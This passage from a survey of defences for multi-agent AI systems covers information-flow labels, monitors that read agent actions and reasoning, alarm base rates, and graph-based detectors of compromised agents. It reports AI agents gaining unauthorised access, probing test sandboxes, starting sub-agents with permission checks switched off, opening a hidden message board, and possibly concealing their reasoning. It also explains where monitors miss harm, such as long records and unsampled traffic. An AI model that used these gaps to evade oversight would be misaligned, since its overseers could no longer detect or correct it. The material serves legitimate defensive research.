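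Wu and Gong tested Distributed Sentinel on 200 scenarios, of which 160 broke a rule and 40 were harmless. It caught 96% of the violations, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 judging each action separately and 48% for a keyword filter. However, the published scores imply that it also blocked 11 of the 40 harmless scenarios, or more than a quarter, while the other two methods blocked none. Participants in the paper's user study expected it to block fewer than 2% of legitimate operations, which seems too optimistic.

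Wu and Gong deal with rewording by tracking where information came from, which a summary can't change. They argue that if the software keeps every source's restrictions, it may block too much but will never miss a violation. This argument is sound once the right token is attached, but a small language model first has to recognise which project or person a message refers to, and it may fail to connect "the login fix" with Titan. The guarantee also assumes that each department has recorded its restrictions in a form the software can check.

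Another approach is to work out afterwards what influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's log for links between untrusted data and sensitive actions. It looks first for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it gives a language model the history with the suspect data replaced by something neutral, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can reveal an email that changed which tool an agent used without contributing any words to the result.

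On 400 scenarios, half of them with a real link, NeuroTaint missed 13 links and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the misses, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the trace. NeuroTaint is accurate enough for investigating incidents. It is less suitable for blocking forbidden flows, because it runs only after the agent has finished and an attacker could keep trying until one attempt went undetected.

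Cai and colleagues also ran a version of FIDES on these scenarios, and it did little better than chance, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. This result is weaker evidence against FIDES than it appears. FIDES treats any route from untrusted data to an action as a possible influence, so most of the false alarms come from deliberate caution. Forty of the misses came from four software frameworks on which the tested version never raised an alarm, which suggests a problem with the setup.

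### Deciding when to lift a label

If labels could only become stricter, the invoice firm could never pay a supplier that had really changed banks. A person or program must therefore be able to mark untrusted data as trusted, or secret data as fit to release. An attacker who can influence that decision can get a forbidden flow allowed without bypassing the gate.

A person can decide, as when the employee calls the supplier. This is the safest option for changes to bank details, which are rare and costly to get wrong. It works less well for routine decisions because of approval fatigue.

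FIDES can remove a label automatically when the data is too small to carry an instruction. A yes-or-no answer holds a single bit, so a policy may let the planner act on it even if it came from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues argue that one such answer is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. They left such restricted answers out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

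The limit applies to each answer, not to the total amount of information. A ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, so 34 yes-or-no answers could convey all of it. Restricted answers are a good defence against hidden instructions, but they protect poorly against lies because even one false bit can do harm. If the planner asks whether the supplier has confirmed its new account, and the isolated model looks for the answer in the fraudster's email, a false "yes" is enough for the fraud to succeed.

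*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model, the verifier, to decide whether to allow a flow. Every agent and every piece of information gets a number, and lower numbers mean greater trust and greater secrecy. An agent may read information that is less trusted than itself, but may act on it only after the verifier has checked that it is safe and relevant to the task. The verifier can also release a cleaned-up version of secret information.

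In 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, applications and system messages, ten models took unsafe actions 56% to 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW and never with it. They completed 92% to 99% of the tasks correctly with it, compared with 5% to 31% without it. These are the best results of any system in this section, but Li and colleagues designed the scenarios themselves and intended them to mislead agents. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the verifier would obstruct ordinary work.

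The design also gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive. The verifier is a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests), so an attacker can try to deceive it. A single number can't show that a confidential complaint from an unknown sender is both secret and untrusted. Agents can also earn trust through good behaviour, once a score based on their recent actions exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If the score is an equally weighted average that starts from the paper's neutral setting, a patient attacker could pass that threshold with 49 harmless actions. Li and colleagues' main safeguard is to log every label change with its reasons and lower an agent's trust after a violation, but the first violation may already have done the damage.

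### Flows that bypass the gate

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless. A reply can still leak data if the program that displays it automatically loads an image from an attacker-chosen address containing the data. The EchoLeak attack needed no click from the user, so operators can't assume that data leaves only when someone decides to send it. Costa and colleagues note that the gate can also check replies where they might have consequences.

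Information can also escape through an agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a secret file and then emails a supplier only if the file mentions a merger. The email may contain nothing secret, but anyone who sees it and understands the pattern learns about the merger. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it completely would mean banning almost every public action after an agent had read anything secret, which would make most agents useless. They leave this kind of leak possible, the same compromise that web browsers make, and for most companies that is reasonable.

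CaMeL has a similar gap in how it tracks which data is trusted. For example, a program might start with "pay today" set to no and change it to yes if an email contains the word "urgent". If the email doesn't contain that word, the setting stays at no and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's software in 2026, and acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it. Their mathematical argument relies on software that tracks such influences correctly, so it gives a stronger guarantee than the software available today provides.

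*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove how information will flow. It proposes building the labels into the programming language, so that software could reject a forbidden flow before the program ran. Researchers have done this for conventional languages, but a planning model would have to write correct programs in a stricter language.

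The systems also rely on some inputs being safe. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages and tool descriptions are safe, although attackers have hidden malicious instructions in tool descriptions. An operator that installs a tool from an outside developer should therefore review the tool's description or label that description untrusted.

Labels have no effect when agents exchange data through a route the software doesn't monitor, such as the secret message board one of OpenAI's agents set up in 2026. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that guarantees about information flow depend on confining the agents, which means closing every route except those with a gate. They add that traditional methods of finding and narrowing hidden routes may not be enough as agents become more strategic.

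## Monitoring each agent's behaviour while it runs

Gates stop only the flows that an operator has thought to forbid. To notice other harm, the operator needs monitors, which are programs that watch agents and raise alarms. Some monitors check an action before it runs and can block it, while others read the record afterwards and can only report problems. The table lists the main ways to monitor a single agent.

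| Monitor | What it reads | When it raises an alarm | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Details of an action, such as the tool, amount or recipient | The action meets a condition that someone wrote down | Harm that nobody foresaw |
| Decoy | Attempts to use a fake credential or record | Anything uses it | Harm that never touches it |
| Statistical baseline | Counts of activity over time | Activity departs from the agent's usual level | Slow changes and single harmful acts |
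| Language model | Actions, messages or written reasoning | Its suspicion score passes a threshold | Harm buried in long records, and errors it shares with the agent |

### Fixed rules and decoys

A fixed rule is a condition written in conventional code. For example, the invoice firm could raise an alarm whenever the payment agent pays an account that changed within the past 30 days. This rule needs only the payment request and the date of the last change, so running it on every payment takes very little computation. It would have caught the fraud no matter how convincing the forged email was.

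Rules catch only the behaviour that the people who wrote them foresaw. When the payment agent in the earlier example split an €18,000 bill into two payments of €9,000, a rule about single payments above €10,000 would have raised no alarm. The firm could instead add up each supplier's payments over a week, but someone has to think of that first. The problem is worse for agents with a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer, because many different commands can do the same thing. A rule that looks for the usual delete command will miss a short program that deletes the same files.

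A decoy is a credential, file or record that no legitimate task requires, so any use of it is suspicious. The invoice firm could leave a fake bank password in a shared folder, or list a fake supplier in its database, and raise an alarm if an agent tried to use either. Decoys can also show where information has travelled. If each agent has access to a different fake password and an outsider tries the intake agent's, the leak probably began with that agent.

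Harmless work rarely triggers a well-placed decoy, so a decoy's false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that a monitor wrongly flags, can be very low. But an agent searching a whole folder will open the fake password along with everything else, so it is better to raise the alarm when something uses the password than when something reads it. Decoys work well against an agent that lacks a permission and tries whatever credentials it can find. They wouldn't have helped against the forged email, because every agent in that fraud used only the records its job required.

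### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline describes how an agent normally behaves, so software can detect a change without anyone specifying in advance what the harm will look like. Its inputs are usually counts, such as outside requests per minute or files opened per hour. A limit on each minute's count would catch a sudden burst but could miss a moderate rise that lasts for hours. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, adds up small excesses until they become large enough to matter:

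S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the number of requests in minute t, m is the agent's normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S is the running total of the excess, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The total can't fall below zero, so quiet periods don't offset a later excess.

Suppose an agent normally makes 4 outside requests a minute, and the operator sets k to 1 and h to 8. If the agent starts making 7 requests a minute, each minute adds 7 − 4 − 1 = 2 to the total. After five minutes the total is 10, which is the first time it exceeds h.

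A higher h causes fewer false alarms but slows detection. If the agent's requests arrive at random around its usual average, chance runs of busy minutes will set off about five false alarms a day. Raising h to 16 reduces that to about one every six days, but the monitor then needs nine minutes to detect the rise to 7.

The test can miss a small or slow change. If the agent settles at 5 requests a minute, a typical minute adds nothing to the total, although the agent is making 1,440 extra requests a day. The operator also has to update m as legitimate work changes, and these updates can absorb a gradual drift into m. If the operator recalculates m every week, and the agent's rate grows by half a request a minute each week, the agent will go from 4 requests a minute to 14 in 20 weeks without its average ever exceeding the allowance.

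The test also works badly for an agent whose normal work varies widely. Suppose a research agent makes 40 requests in one minute and none in the next nine. Its average is also 4 a minute, but every busy minute adds 35 to the total and sets off the alarm. Raising h to 35 would stop these alarms, but a steady rise to 7 would then take 18 minutes to detect, and 40 harmful requests in one of the usual busy minutes would look normal. Many agents are uneven like this because they can try a different route each time they meet an obstacle.

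Even for a steady agent, a baseline measures how much the agent does, not what its actions mean. The payment to the fraudster did not stand out from the agent's other payments that day.

### Language models that read actions

A language model used as a monitor can take the meaning of an agent's actions into account. It receives the agent's task and a record of its actions, scores how suspicious the actions look, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The monitor also needs to know what the task allows, since the same network request might be routine in one job and a breach in another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside organisations that test the company's models for hacking ability to give their monitors the scope of each test.

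Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview includes unusually detailed figures on monitoring. The company uses another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read records of its employees' AI use afterwards. It compared a monitor that answered immediately with one that first reasoned in writing. The table shows the percentage of cases each flagged.

| What the monitor read | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
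|---|---|---|
| Invented records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92 | 100 |
| Attempts at a hidden side task, by agents that reasoned in writing (SHADE-Arena) | 94 | 97 |
| Hidden side tasks that the agent completed (Minimal-LinuxBench) | 70 | 93 |
| Twenty hard cases (MonitorBench Hard) | 90 | 87 |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 68 | 63 |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5 | 32 |
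| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3 | 1 |

The clearest weakness is on long records. With 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) of harmless work in front, the reasoning monitor missed more than a third of the hard cases. The result with harmless text on both sides is less relevant to Anthropic's own system, because that system runs the monitor many times as a record grows. The effect of length also depends on the material. On Anthropic's own set of cases, the reasoning monitor caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens in front.

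The last row gives the flag rate rather than the false-positive rate because nobody knows exactly how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. If harmful exchanges are rare, the two rates must be close. The reasoning monitor caught more on most of the tests but flagged about three times as many exchanges in ordinary work.

Which records a monitor reads can matter as much as how well it reasons. At the invoice firm, a monitor that read only the payment agent's record would probably have raised no alarm, because that record showed a known supplier, a matching account number and proper permission. A monitor that read the intake agent's record would have had a better chance of raising one, because that record showed that the change of bank details was based on a single email.

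### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. The reasoning can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from the actions. Two payments of €9,000 look ordinary, but the payment agent might have written in its reasoning that smaller payments don't need a manager's approval. An operator may also see the reasoning early enough to prevent the action.

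Anthropic tested a monitor on agents' written reasoning alone, and it flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena runs chosen because the agents had been especially stealthy. It still flagged 97% when the researchers removed direct discussion of the hidden goal, so it apparently didn't depend on an outright admission. It flagged only 72% of short pieces of reasoning that a model wrote while playing a misaligned character. In some of the misses, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which an operator might still want to know about. The monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic.

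Evidence from real incidents is also fairly encouraging. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for METR, Rein (2026) observes that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made their misbehaviour much easier to notice. He expects this advantage to weaken if models become better at hiding what they do. He recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and protecting the software that records and displays it as carefully as any other security system.

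An agent's written reasoning is much less useful for detecting honest errors. An agent that believes a forged email has no improper purpose for a monitor to find, and the intake agent's reasoning would have stated only that the supplier had changed banks. Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the action, and an operator normally can't read the reasoning of another company's agents. Training a model against a monitor can teach it concealment, so Anthropic tries not to train on written reasoning, although it found in 2026 that some training runs had done so by accident.

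### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents exchange a million messages a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about ten true alarms (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about 10,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.01 = 9,999.9). The chance that any particular alarm is true is

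9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

False alarms outnumber true ones because there are about 100,000 harmless messages for every harmful one, which is known as the base-rate problem. Catching all the harmful messages instead of 99% would add only one true alarm every ten days. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

If a person needed two minutes to assess each alarm, 10,000 alarms would take about 333 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. A monitor like this could by itself cause one of the failures that concern Reid and colleagues, oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene."

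False alarms also make true ones easier to dismiss. A reviewer who rejected every alarm in the example would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all the harm. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, which uses automated monitors to check its training environments. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

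### Staged checks and joined alarms

An operator can reduce false alarms by checking in stages. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything, a slower and more thorough one checks only what the first flagged, and people review what remains. If the second monitor in the example also caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1%, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keep 9.8 of the 9.9 true ones. About one alarm in 11 would then be true, instead of one in 1,000.

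In practice, monitors rarely make independent errors, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The second stage works better if it has information the first one lacked, such as the supplier's payment history.

Anthropic uses such a pipeline for its own agents. The second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads whole exchanges, and researchers review about 50 records a week from the pipeline as a whole. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five records of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the end of the pipeline. If the same rates applied to the million messages, about 500 alarms would remain each day, and 8 of them would be true, which is about one in 60, up from one in 1,000. Two of the ten harmful messages would never reach a person, though five records are far too few to measure this loss precisely.

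The second stage can discard correct alarms when it is set up to look for something else. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline didn't pass them on, probably because its second stage focuses on the most dangerous behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them. The pipeline did find several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means. An operator who wants to catch both sabotage and honest mistakes may need a separate second stage for each.

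Grouping alarms by job can help even more than adding a stage. Suppose the million messages belong to 20,000 jobs of 50 messages each, and all ten harmful messages come from the same job. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless job has half a false alarm on average. If the operator investigates only jobs with at least five alarms, about three harmless jobs a day will reach that threshold by chance. The harmful job will have about ten alarms, so it is almost certain to reach it too. The operator would have about four jobs to investigate each day instead of 10,000 alarms.

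This depends on two favourable assumptions, that false alarms are scattered at random and that the harmful messages occur together. In practice, a harmless job about computer security might set off an alarm with every message. And if each harmful message came from a different job, the rule would probably miss all ten. Joining alarms is therefore a good way to find persistent misbehaviour but is likely to miss a single bad payment, so the most serious alarms should go straight to a person.

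An operator can also combine different kinds of alarm. A supplier's change of bank details is usually legitimate, and so is a first payment to an account, but the invoice firm should investigate when one soon follows the other. To find these combinations, the operator must keep records for long enough. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

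### Activity that monitors never read

A monitor's catch rate applies only to what it reads. Language models are expensive to run on everything, so operators often check a sample. The next table gives the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic checked, as reported by ai.rud.is from the August 2026 document. The last column gives the number of harmful exchanges needed for the monitor to have at least an even chance of reading one. An exchange counts as harmful if the harm is visible anywhere in what the monitor reads, including the agent's earlier work.

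| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Harmful exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common agent software, with written reasoning | The agent's output | 100% | 1 |
| Other tool use, with written reasoning | The agent's output | 5% | 14 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The whole exchange | 25% | 3 |
| Other tool use | The whole exchange | 0.2% | 347 |
| All other traffic | The whole exchange | 0.02% | 3,466 |

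Checking the riskiest activity most often makes sense, but the operator has to know where the risk is. ai.rud.is reports that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic of which Anthropic sampled 0.2%. In a separate case, old instructions led one employee's agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. The monitoring did not cover these agents, and Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted many computing jobs. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

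Monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the filters and the logging on conversations between Anthropic's models and outside contractors, so for eleven months there was no record of what the filters would have flagged. These were conversations with people rather than agents working together, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way. To tell whether a lack of alarms means that nothing is wrong or that the monitor is off, an operator can send a known harmful example through the live system every day and check that an alarm follows.

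Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with that rating as their best guess. They base this more on the models' still-limited abilities than on the safeguards. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They also doubt that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

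Their review is short and relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent test of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change before publication. Their judgement gives other operators good reason to be cautious, since few are likely to monitor their agents as thoroughly as Anthropic does.

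### Checking actions before they run

An alarm raised after an agent has acted may come too late to prevent harm. Rein cites a case in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent taking 30 actions an hour would take about 75 more in that time.

Checking each action before it runs avoids this delay, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a 200-action job is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If each block ends the job, most jobs of this length will fail. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the chance falls to 2%. Monitors that block actions therefore need either a much lower false-positive rate than monitors that only report, or a gentler response, such as asking the agent to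 try another approach.

One way to achieve a low rate is to look for a narrow kind of harm. After several of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly reach the internet. When it detects this behaviour, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

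*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team of 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked offline in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A classifier screened each command and file change before the agent could carry it out, and another monitor reviewed all of the team's actions afterwards.

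The agents' output came to about 2 billion tokens, a third of what an earlier proof had required. Keeping pace with them would have taken roughly 3,500 people reading 250 words a minute without a break. Automated monitors can therefore cover a group of agents that people could not keep up with, and an operator with enough computing power doesn't have to rely on samples. However, these agents had one mathematical goal, a few tools and no contact with outsiders, so harmful actions would probably have been easier to recognise than in a company where agents email strangers and move money.

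Checking every action doesn't reveal harm that is visible only across several agents' records. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed in the GTG-1002 incident, in which someone had deliberately split harmful tasks across a system of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that such harm might also arise unintentionally, if harmless quirks in individual agents combine into a bad outcome for the whole group. To detect such harm, a monitor has to compare agents and follow the messages between them.

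## Finding the harmful agent from the pattern of messages

A message can look normal on its own but out of place beside other messages, so a monitor that reads only that message can miss the problem. Suppose four agents review the same invoice, and one of them writes, "The account details are confirmed, so we can pay today." This message deserves a second look if the other three agents are still waiting to hear from the supplier, or if the same agent wrote a minute earlier that it couldn't confirm the account.

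Researchers represent the system as an interaction graph, with agents as points and the messages between them as lines. Software can then compare each agent with the agents around it and with its own earlier output. In most published tests of this approach, a group of agents discusses a question over several rounds while some of them push the rest towards a wrong answer or a harmful action.

### How a graph detector works

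*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that later studies commonly use as a benchmark. At the end of each round of discussion, the detector first uses an embedding model to convert text into lists of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Each agent gets a list that represents what it has written so far, and each line on the graph gets one that represents the messages sent along it.

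A graph neural network, a program that learns from data arranged as points and lines, then updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours:

new hᵢ = combine(old hᵢ, summary of hⱼ and eᵢⱼ for every agent j that sends messages to i)

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for agent i, and eᵢⱼ is the list for the messages between i and j. During training, the program learns how to summarise and combine these lists.

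A much simpler version shows why this helps. Suppose each agent has a single number, which measures how strongly it urges immediate payment, and the update is

new hᵢ = a × hᵢ + b × (average of the neighbours' h)

Suppose also that training sets a = 1 and b = −1, so the new number is the difference between an agent and its neighbours. The detector then converts this difference, x, into a probability that the agent is harmful, here with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.4))). All the numbers in this example are invented.

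| Agent | Neighbours | Own number | Neighbours' average | Difference | Probability of being harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and D | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 2% |
| B | A and C | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.25 | Under 1% |
| C | B and D | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 95% |
| D | A and C | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 | Under 1% |

Agent C stands out because its score of 0.9 differs a lot from its neighbours' scores. If all four agents had scored 0.9, every difference would be zero and the detector would flag none of them. Agent D's score also differs a lot from its neighbours' scores, but only because C is one of those neighbours. A detector that used only the size of the difference, not its direction, might flag D as well. Repeating the update adds information from agents two steps away, which can help separate such cases.

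As its last step, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing lines of every agent it flags. In the next round, C could still read what the others wrote, but no other agent would receive its messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the spread of an attack without preventing it, because some agents are already compromised by the time the detector identifies an attacker.

### Learning from attacks or from normal work

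Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on simulated attacks in which they knew which agents were the attackers. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, that share rose from 29% to 46% over three further rounds without G-Safeguard, and was 28% with it. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star, it rose from 25% to 74% without G-Safeguard and reached 29% with it.

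The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 51% to 12%. In a role-playing system built with Camel, it identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy.

However, when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. In the chain, for instance, 29% misbehaved with the detector and 21% without it. Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and conclude that it generalises to other models, but these results are an exception.

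Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to relying on labelled attacks because real attacks are rare and well hidden, so an operator will have few examples, and a detector trained on one kind may miss another. Their detector, *BlindGuard*, learns only from normal conversations. It combines each agent's own embedding with the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average of the whole group's. To create examples of harmful agents, it adds random noise to some of the normal ones. It then learns to represent normal agents similarly and the corrupted ones differently.

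When BlindGuard is running, an agent's score is

score = −(average similarity between the agent and every agent in the group, itself included)

A higher score means more suspicion. Suppose three normal agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to agent C. Each normal agent scores −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/4, or about −0.78, while C scores −(1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4, or about −0.48, so C is the most suspicious.

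If C convinces D, and the two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the other two, all four agents score about −0.63, and the scores don't show which pair is harmful. If C convinced B as well, the one honest agent would look the most suspicious. A score like this treats the majority as normal, so it is weakest once a fault has spread widely. The four AI Village agents that spent days hunting for a mailing list that had never existed would have looked normal, since they all agreed.

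Random noise is also a crude imitation of an attack, because a fluent lie may stay closer to ordinary text. The detector can therefore handle unknown attacks only if they change an agent's output enough. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues criticise existing graph detectors for relying on embeddings of whole sentences, which can miss small but important differences in wording. Their system, XG-Guard, also examines individual words and indicates which ones contributed to a detection.

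In the July 2026 version of their paper, Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard generalises better than detectors trained on labelled attacks. In two later studies, one of which shares several authors with the BlindGuard paper, BlindGuard did worse overall than G-Safeguard. But both studies used the same broad kinds of attack that G-Safeguard was designed for (malicious prompts, poisoned memories and manipulated tools), so they don't settle whether BlindGuard generalises better.

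### Separating attackers from the agents they mislead

At the invoice firm, the records agent spread a false account number without being compromised itself. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call such agents "infected", meaning that the attacker doesn't control them and that they resisted the attack at first but later gave in. When the researchers guarded only against attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they also guarded against infected agents.

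INFA-Guard gives each agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. It calculates them from the agent's latest output, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds. The change matters because an infected agent should shift from normal to harmful output, while an attacker may be harmful from the start.

The detector also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, it receives a penalty for labelling an agent infected if no neighbour looks harmful:

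penalty = P(infected) × (1 − highest neighbour P(attacker))² × (1 − highest neighbour P(infected))²

Suppose the detector gives an agent an 80% chance of being infected, and no neighbour has more than a 10% chance of being an attacker or infected. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.9², or about 0.52. If one neighbour instead has a 90% chance of being an attacker, the penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.1² × 0.9², or less than 0.01.

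This rule could mislead a detector at the invoice firm. The checking agent got the false number from the database, not from another agent's message. If the graph showed only messages, the checking agent might have no harmful neighbour, and the rule would make the detector more likely to classify it as healthy. An operator would need to include shared databases and files in the graph.

Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on GPT-4o-mini agents in randomly connected networks. The table gives attack success rates after three rounds, in per cent.

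| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Malicious prompts, maths problems | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Manipulated tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

INFA-Guard has a language model remove harmful content from infected agents' replies instead of disconnecting those agents. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. Replacement suits a debate in which all the agents do the same job, but at the invoice firm it might replace the intake agent with a second payment agent, leaving no agent to read the email.

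*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2026) also avoids cutting lines, because that can block useful information. Its graph has a separate point for each agent in each round. Lines connect an agent to itself in the next round and to any agent that used its message. A quick detector first picks out the most suspicious points using only the agents' responses. A language model trained for this search then explores outwards from those points, reading messages, memories and tool results. At each step, it either selects another point to add or stops.

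PropGuard then checks each point in the suspicious region and classifies the immediate cause of any harm as a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. A harmful point counts as a source if no other harmful point leads to it. PropGuard repairs the sources, for instance by cleaning a memory or regenerating a response, and reruns everything that depended on them. If it had worked in the forged email case, it would have traced the payment back to the intake agent's message, corrected that message and rerun the later steps. But this would have been safe only if the payment agent had not yet sent real money.

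In a chain of agents, attacks succeeded 38% of the time without a defence and 10% with PropGuard, averaged over five attack settings. The rates were 20% for INFA-Guard, 21% for G-Safeguard and 22% for *GUARDIAN*, which also follows how the graph changes over time but learns without labelled attacks. With PropGuard, the system as a whole withstood the attack on 89% of tasks, up from 63% without a defence. However, PropGuard's search needs detailed labels. Yan and colleagues trained it on simulated attacks for which they knew the full path of the harm.

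### Judging a message before delivery

A detector that waits for an agent to respond may be too late to stop a leak or a payment. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how a message would affect the group before any agent receives it. The researchers first ran a small experiment, attacking one of six agents through a tool and comparing the result with a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the state of the whole system changed by 52%. They take this as evidence that small disturbances add up as agents communicate.

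The 52% figure may be due more to the measure than to the agents. If the system's state is an average of the agents' states, 3% changes in those states can change the average by 52% only when the original states nearly cancel out. The average is then so small that even a small change is a large percentage of it.

SAIGuard adds the new message to its recipient's numbers and passes the result through a graph neural network with two layers, which stand in for two rounds of conversation. No language model has to run the conversation itself. A second network then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. Because Shi and colleagues trained it only on normal conversations, it should reconstruct normal states well and unusual ones badly. SAIGuard treats a message as risky if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, exceeds

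median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median is calculated from the errors on normal conversations, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of those errors from that value. With a median of 0.10 and a MAD of 0.02, the threshold would be about 0.19. A few extreme values in the normal data barely affect this threshold, but they could distort one based on the mean and standard deviation.

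SAIGuard blocks risky messages that come from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard deletes it and has the sender write it again. Shi and colleagues compared this approach with several others in groups of eight GPT-4o-mini agents, with three attacks in each group. The table gives average percentages over four types of attack and four network shapes.

| Defence | Tasks completed correctly | Attacks that succeeded |
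|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 34.6 |
| BlindGuard | 76.1 | 20.3 |
| G-Safeguard | 79.5 | 17.4 |
| XG-Guard | 80.1 | 16.5 |
| SAIGuard | 89.8 | 5.4 |

SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard comes mostly from its handling of poisoned memories and tool attacks. It reduced the success rate of poisoned memories from 51% to 3%, while XG-Guard reduced it to 39%. For tool attacks, SAIGuard reduced the rate from 54% to 10%, and XG-Guard reduced it to 18%. SAIGuard was barely better against malicious prompts, which succeeded 8.5% of the time against it and 9.1% against XG-Guard.

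On poisoned memories, 98% of the messages the system flagged were harmful, and it flagged 99% of the harmful ones. Both figures were still above 95% without simulation, so most of the detection must come from recognising unusual messages.

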